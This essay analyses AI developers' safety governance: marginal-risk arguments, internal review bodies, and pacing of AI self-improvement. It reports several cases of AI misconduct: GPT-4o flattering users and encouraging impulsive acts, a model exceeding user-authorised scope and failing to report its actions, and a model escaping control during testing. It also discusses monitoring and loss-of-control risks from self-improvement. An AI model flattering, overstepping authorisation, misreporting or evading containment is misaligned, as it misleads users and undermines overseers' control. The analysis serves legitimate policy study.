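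Releasing a model usually adds some risk even when rivals have built similar ones. It gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break and another company to steal a model from, and it may be better at the dangerous task than existing models. A developer that claims to add no risk should have to show that none of this applies.

### Ten developers who might be wrong

The five-developer example assumes that rivals have built the capability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) helps explain how that can happen even when most developers judge correctly. If any member of a group can act without the others' agreement, what happens depends on the member who is most optimistic about the result.

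Suppose a capability would do more harm than good. Ten developers assess it independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one builds it, even if none of them is reckless or greedy. To reduce the group's chance of a mistake to 10 per cent, each developer would have to reduce its own to about 1 per cent.

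The calculation holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10 per cent. Actual developers read much of the same research and face similar commercial pressures, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give more weight to the group's judgement. If the ten developers built the capability only when at least six thought it worthwhile, the chance of building it by mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. They would have to share their conclusions and accept being outvoted. Giving every developer a veto would let a single overcautious company block something useful.

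The unilateralist's curse gets worse when developers count only the risk they would add themselves. Suppose nine of ten developers rightly reject a capability as harmful, but the tenth wrongly decides to build it. The other nine may then calculate that building it too would add little or no risk. Even if those calculations are right, all ten could end up selling something that nine of them had judged harmful.

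### The dispute over version 3

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends building AI in a world with many developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, so the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". This is a good reason to care about safeguards, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a particular capability is worth having.

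Williams and Freund accept that competition creates a real problem for Anthropic. In their view, it had three options. It could have kept its commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they consider the best option.

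The old policy may also have discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under version 3, it can admit that a risk is high without having to pause.

That freedom also worries critics. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would show the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admitted a high risk but defended the release would cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting.

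Some critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to think the promise was binding. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

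The timing is harder to defend because, by its own account, Anthropic gave up the absolute limit before the situation that would have justified doing so had arisen. It could have kept the limit until a careless rival appeared, as OpenAI's clause requires. Williams and Freund object that such exceptions tempt a company to understate its marginal risk. That is true, but version 3 also allows arguments from marginal risk, so it creates the same temptation.

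Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, mainly because of the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. They still complain that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" in the reports. The August report was more candid than that complaint might suggest. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that a labelling error had left about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors without its biological safeguards over almost a year. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind because the company published so much information it could have withheld.

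Williams and Freund also argued that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and risk reports at least every six months, but said transparency alone was not enough. The five developers, for example, could all publish accurate reports every six months and the yearly risk would still be 5 per cent until a law or an agreement made all of them add safeguards or withdraw their models.

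## Who reviews a planned capability inside the company

Safety frameworks leave many decisions to reviewers' judgement, such as whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Reviewers' influence on a project depends on when they see it, what evidence they get and who can overrule them.

| Review | Can it act before training? | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
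| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Rarely; it mostly sees finished models, and sometimes models still in development | Capability tests and a report on safeguards | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names |
| Anthropic's Risk Report process | Partly; it can affect development plans, but each report assesses existing models | Tests, safeguards and comments from staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
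| Google's AI Principles review | Yes, if a team submits its project early enough | Likely benefits and harms of a product or deal | Reviewers, with senior executives taking the hardest cases |
| Microsoft's impact assessment and sensitive uses review | Yes for a new product, though the product may use a model that already exists | The team's account of the purpose, the users and the possible harms | Reviewers in each part of the company, with a central office for sensitive cases |

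### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, in 2023. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also reviews agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them.

Staff put the results of the framework's automated tests in a "Capabilities Report". The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a "Safeguards Report" covering the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

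The group can only make recommendations. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can do so without the group. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who often recommends delay depends for reappointment on the people whose launches the member wants to delay. Under the framework, the group should also keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

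The board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but only if directors learn about a problem in time.

European law adds another board, that of OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited. According to OpenAI's legal framework, the subsidiary is responsible for following the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. These rules mainly cover models OpenAI has released to the public.

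None of these reviews starts with a proposal to train a model for a new capability. The earliest the Safety Advisory Group is likely to see a model is partway through development, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model during development. In a few days of testing, Astra had done so well at cyberattacks that the company could not rule out a Critical capability, and it announced this the morning after reaching that conclusion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. Astra may already have had the capability by then, so the remaining choice was how to contain it. The announcement does not name the person or body that made the decision.

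### Anthropic's executives and trustees

At Anthropic, specialists draft each Risk Report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release it covers should go ahead. The officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, also checks major contracts against it.

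The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the directors, normally receive the report after the executives have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to the choice of reviewers.

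Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything in the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can embarrass the company but cannot stop a release. Anthropic has to use them if the Trust asks for a review, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusions.

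Much of the scrutiny from Anthropic's risk reporting comes after the decision, because the company does not have to publish a Risk Report before each release. If it starts using a much riskier model internally between reports, it has 30 days from recognising the additional risk to publish an analysis. The next full report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

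Employees also make it harder for the executives to understate a risk. At least 200 of them receive each report in full, and anyone at the company can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. But when a team first proposes a new capability, the policy does not require a similar document that employees could read and object to.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's review began in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive published a set of rules in *AI at Google: our principles* (Pichai, 2018).

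The rules contained a net-benefit test for both development and use. Google would go ahead where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

Pichai also listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies mainly meant to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
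- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Only the first item had an exception for cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so no benefit, however large, could justify a weapons project.

Google then created a body to apply the principles. Walker describes it in *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (2018). A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment, senior experts gave advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews by the end of that year. Most projects passed, but one review led Google to withhold a general-purpose facial recognition service from sale until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

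In a later case, Google's reviewers could not block the launch of the Bard chatbot. Alba and Love report in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, 2023) that reviewers judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that the head of their team overruled them. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added further risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with additional safeguards.

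On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. Manyika and Hassabis gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI together, including for national security.

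Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning red lines it had set for itself. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of a union of its workers, objected that Google had not consulted its employees or the public. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team and later wrote the paper against fully autonomous agents, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

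Google's new principles still call for models and applications whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and for human oversight in line with international law and human rights. But reviewers must now weigh weapons projects that they once had to refuse. They can count national security as a benefit, so they may well approve one.

The spread of general-purpose AI is the weaker of Google's reasons for the change. A developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a general model, but the old list covered only what Google itself designed or deployed. The argument about democracies is stronger because it explains why Google might want to build some of the things on the list.

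Google DeepMind has an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), the company says the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. Because the council reviews research, it could in theory question a capability before anyone trains a model to have it.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft starts its review earlier than the other companies. Its *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires a team to assess a system's likely effects while it is still defining the product, and to get its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage.

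A team at Microsoft must report a system to the company's central Office of Responsible AI if the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft calls these "sensitive uses". In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

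One of these reviews concerned a tool like the hypothetical voice feature. According to Dave and Dastin in *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Reuters, 2021), Microsoft's panel weighed the benefits of a voice-copying tool for people with impaired speech against the danger of political fakes. The panel approved the tool but restricted its use by requiring proof that the speaker had consented and having trained staff approve purchases.

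The *Responsible AI Standard* also contains part of a need test. For each intended use, the team must explain how the system will solve the problem, and the standard notes that there may be several valid ways to solve it. But it doesn't require the team to choose the least risky way, or to drop the project if a simpler tool would do.

Like a start-up that builds on another company's model, a Microsoft team that uses an OpenAI model can review the product early but not the capability.

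Even a required review may not take place. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major models before release. Roose reports in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (New York Times, 2024) that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

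### How a flattering chatbot passed its review

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a review that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users (the technical term is sycophancy), agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

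The flattery was a by-product of changes that OpenAI made to use feedback, memory and recent data better. Each change looked helpful when staff tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

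Before the launch, automated tests measured the update's skills in areas such as mathematics and programming, as well as its general helpfulness and behaviour. Safety tests checked for dangerous answers, and expert testers talked with the model to form an overall impression of it. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

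The update did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured flattery.

The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. The company launched it because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

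The trial with users was a poor way to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval, then relied on their immediate reactions to judge the result. If people enjoy flattery, it will raise both measures. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as whether people made worse decisions after talking to the model.

The *Preparedness Framework* would not have helped either. Version 2, which OpenAI had published only ten days earlier, does not track flattery. It also has no threshold for persuasion that might have prompted someone to look at how the model influenced people.

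Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to do this based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even if trials with users looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates as well as large ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, who led safety work at the company, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. These measured whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. So bad behaviour can now stop a launch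 at OpenAI. But the reviewers had test results to support this decision, and the promise that testers' impressions would be enough to stop a launch is harder to keep.

### How much influence reviewers have

Interviews with responsible-AI staff, whom companies employ to find and reduce harm from AI products, have revealed similar problems across the industry. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 of these staff for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). The staff had little formal authority and were not in charge of the products they wanted to change, so they had to persuade product teams. They did best when they could present a concern as a matter of future regulation or product quality. A reviewer who works this way can get a team to fix a biased feature, but will find it much harder to question whether the feature should exist.

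*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes three further obstacles. Companies organise their work around launches, so a concern that might delay one gets little priority. Managers reward what they can measure, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that reviewers rely on to find out what other teams are doing. People who raise concerns anyway take a personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised groups. The GPT-4o review fits the first two findings closely, although its testers were not ethics staff.

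OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, has left and that his teams have moved to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. OpenAI had already dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI in 2024, and it disbanded that team's apparent successor in February 2026. A new reviewer is less likely to hear about a research project early. Still, these changes don't prove that reviews got worse, since a company may move safety staff closer to the people training its models.

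*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study of 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, also found a problem with timing. The practitioners most often described their organisations as reactive, acting on harms after outside pressure such as bad publicity. They hoped for a process that anticipated harm and allowed them to stop a project.

Some later work tries to raise questions about harm earlier. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies and worked with them and 16 other people to design a form for assessing the possible harms of research. They chose researchers because companies often turn research into products quickly. With such a form, a reviewer could learn about a capability before the company has paid for a large training run, but would still need the power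 to act on it.

Many of the volunteers interviewed in these studies worked on ordinary products, not frontier models, and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence of how often reviewers lose arguments than of how they lose them.

### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson saw OpenAI's reviews firsthand. He worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026, he resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*.

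Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. But he complained that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that the failures this method produces grow more serious as the models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He told Simon (2026), in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken.

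Robinson wants AI companies to face a much stricter safety test. He wants them to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. His argument does not depend on whether anyone needs the capabilities OpenAI is building.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

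The security and monitoring improvements in the reply could prevent another escape during testing, but they don't address the complaint, because they don't give reviewers more time between launches. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same week as Robinson's essay, is stronger evidence for OpenAI, because the company gave up a planned launch after its own tests went badly. But one cancelled launch isn't enough to settle an argument about a company's culture, and Robinson had watched a dozen launches go ahead.

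Robinson also wrote that AI companies don't know how to work with this much care, "but other people do". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's Safety Advisory Group to ask such people for an independent opinion on the evidence before it makes a recommendation, but does not require it to.

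## AI that improves AI as both a goal and a danger threshold

Most capabilities eventually become products, but the main user of an AI system that does AI research is the company that built it, which can use it to develop every other capability sooner. Researchers call this self-improvement, or recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI speeds up the next. Frontier developers are deliberately pursuing it, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each set a danger threshold for it.

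### A goal with a date

Developers rarely announce dates for their capability targets, but in October 2025 Sam Altman did so for two of OpenAI's internal goals. The company wanted an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might fail completely, but thought the public should know about the goals because the effects could be so large.

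The first date has passed, but "intern" is such a loose standard that outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI met it. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in June 2026 that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. Their warning doesn't rule out automating AI research, which is only one kind of work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November.

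OpenAI had classed AI self-improvement as a danger six months before it announced the goals. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks this capability because new capabilities and risks might appear faster than staff could find and control them. In the worst case, people could lose control of the system.

A true automated researcher would come close to the Critical threshold for self-improvement, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company has therefore set a date for reaching roughly the point where its own rules require it to stop. The goal and the rule are compatible only because the halt is temporary. OpenAI can resume development once it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, and it doesn't have to explain why it needs an automated researcher.

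### Two ways to measure the danger

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure self-improvement partly by how much it speeds up progress, but they set the limit at very different speeds.

| Threshold | How the company would recognise it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI must protect the model from theft |
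| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent outperforms human scientists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause | Anthropic plans more security, monitoring and alignment work, but no automatic halt |

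OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. A fifth of the 2024 time would be about four weeks, so the 2024 pace was about 20 weeks per generation. OpenAI calls this fivefold speedup a lagging indicator, and the lag could be serious. If the faster pace had to last three months before it counted, the company would have produced about three new generations by then, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. The other indicator, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give an earlier warning.

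Anthropic defines doubled progress as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In its example, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds algorithms that use compute three times as efficiently, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company working at double speed would achieve an 81-fold scale-up in one year.

On the same scale, OpenAI's fivefold speed would produce a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations, not effective compute. Still, Anthropic's threshold is clearly much lower, and a company that had doubled its speed would be far below the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

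Anthropic plans a more limited response to crossing its threshold, however. It plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry go further, but has not promised to do so alone. For example, it recommends that a developer show that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe.

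### Research at about twice the speed

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR unusual access to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

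METR's published estimate relies mainly on an index that combines benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

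Outsiders who see only released models could easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress on those models could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason if faster development is dangerous, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

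#### What doubled progress implies about researchers

AI has to do much more than double researchers' output to double overall progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In Anthropic's ninefold example, if training compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply a factor of 27 to reach an 81-fold scale-up. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra puts the likely speedup at two to three times.

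Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour by itself has less effect. Suppose labour and compute for experiments are equally important, and AI increases only the labour. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten.

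Cotra notes that this is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. Neither figure is precise, because the first depends on a very simple model of research and the second on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are unreliable. METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that a survey on the use of models was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. But if the true figure is anywhere near ten, a company whose threshold is a doubling of progress will have changed how its researchers work long before reaching it.

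#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

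METR examined that report again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Based on the same definition and METR's results, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

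An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether Anthropic must act, because that depends on whether a doubling has to be plausible or nearly certain. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a doubling, but it lets Anthropic decide whether progress has doubled. If Anthropic decides that it has, its promises to delay in certain situations involving competitors apply.

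In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes that developers regularly publish three figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders anticipate an acceleration in AI development. The third would also give them some of the information they lack about which capabilities developers are targeting.

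### Why want it, and why not

OpenAI describes AI self-improvement as a way of "unlocking helpful capabilities faster", so its value depends on what people would lose by waiting longer for those capabilities.

Slower AI progress would most obviously hurt patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A delay of even a year could mean many more deaths. But in the same essay he calls on developers to improve their models more slowly, so he evidently thinks some delay is justified despite this harm. The medical benefits also come from AI that works on medicine, not from AI that works on AI research. A developer that wants to justify automating AI research must therefore show how much sooner the cures would arrive,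 and how much the extra speed adds to the risk.

Anthropic cited competition to investors, and that reason has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. A third reason is that researchers may need AI's help to keep safety methods up to date with the models. This supports building an automated safety researcher more than building one that makes models more capable. The same model may be able to do both jobs, but the company can still choose which one to assign it.

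The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, publicised a statement condemning Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories include several Nobel laureates, a founder of the AI company xAI, a founder of Hugging Face, and Steven Pinker. They call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance" and particularly object to its pursuit of recursive self-improvement.

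In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that self-improvement is a competitive advantage. The institute supports this with a history of the company's statements. For instance, Anthropic promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" in a leaked 2023 presentation, and disclosed in its 2026 share filing that Claude was writing over 90 per cent of its own code.

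This history is good evidence that Anthropic has pursued AI self-improvement for years while warning about it, but weaker evidence that self-improvement will escape control. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says most experts believe it would, but cites no survey. His case against Anthropic doesn't depend much on one, because Amodei himself warned in September that the process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. Both sides think the danger is serious but disagree about whether a careful company can manage it.

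Aguirre wants Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and to press for laws that make its competitors stop too. Such laws matter because a company that stopped alone might just fall behind. Aguirre objects to the goal itself, so Anthropic could not meet the demand by adding safeguards or working more slowly.

Twelve days later, Amodei published an essay that bears on both demands. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These three arguments are reasons to keep developing AI, but only the first gives a company much reason to hurry, and none shows that AI has to do the research.

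### Proposals to slow the loop

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The project, which forecasts AI development, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. The employees asked for a way to slow automated AI development, without asking developers to abandon it as a goal. Such tools could be useful whether or not anyone later decides that AI should build AI.

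Anthropic had asked for something similar a month earlier. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and suggested nuclear missile agreements as a loose model, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think the call was genuine, and that a slowdown had no chance of happening anyway. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before making the call, which encouraged such doubts.

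#### Amodei's waiting period

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes at length the proposals for a law in Amodei's November essay. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and considers it dangerous and ill-advised for any company.

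To prevent it, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Separately, the government could block a model's public release, its internal use or a frontier training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

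This proposal goes further than the July letter because Amodei rejects full self-improvement outright. But a waiting period wouldn't forbid it. A company could comply by waiting 90 days and then telling its model to build a successor without human help. To rule that out, a law would also have to require people to understand and direct the work.

The waiting period restricts only using the new model to improve capabilities, so staff could still use it to study the model's safety. A company that says it needs AI colleagues for safety research would therefore keep most of what it asked for, although safety research sometimes improves capabilities as well.

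Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay on its own. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company considers this an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It still intends to train the model, but it wanted more time, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

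#### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The forecasts for his proposals are much shorter.

| Measure | Forecast delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
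| 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14 days for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities arrive |

These are Lifland's medians, with wide ranges around them. He generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He thinks the forecast for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

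Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their result is not independent confirmation. Their explanation, which is persuasive even if the exact numbers are wrong, is that a company waiting to use its newest model carries on research with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Delaying a single pretraining run has even less effect because the rest of the company's research continues.

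Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer. He also favours limits on the compute companies can use for AI research. Such limits could have a much greater effect than delaying one large training run, because most research compute is used for other work.

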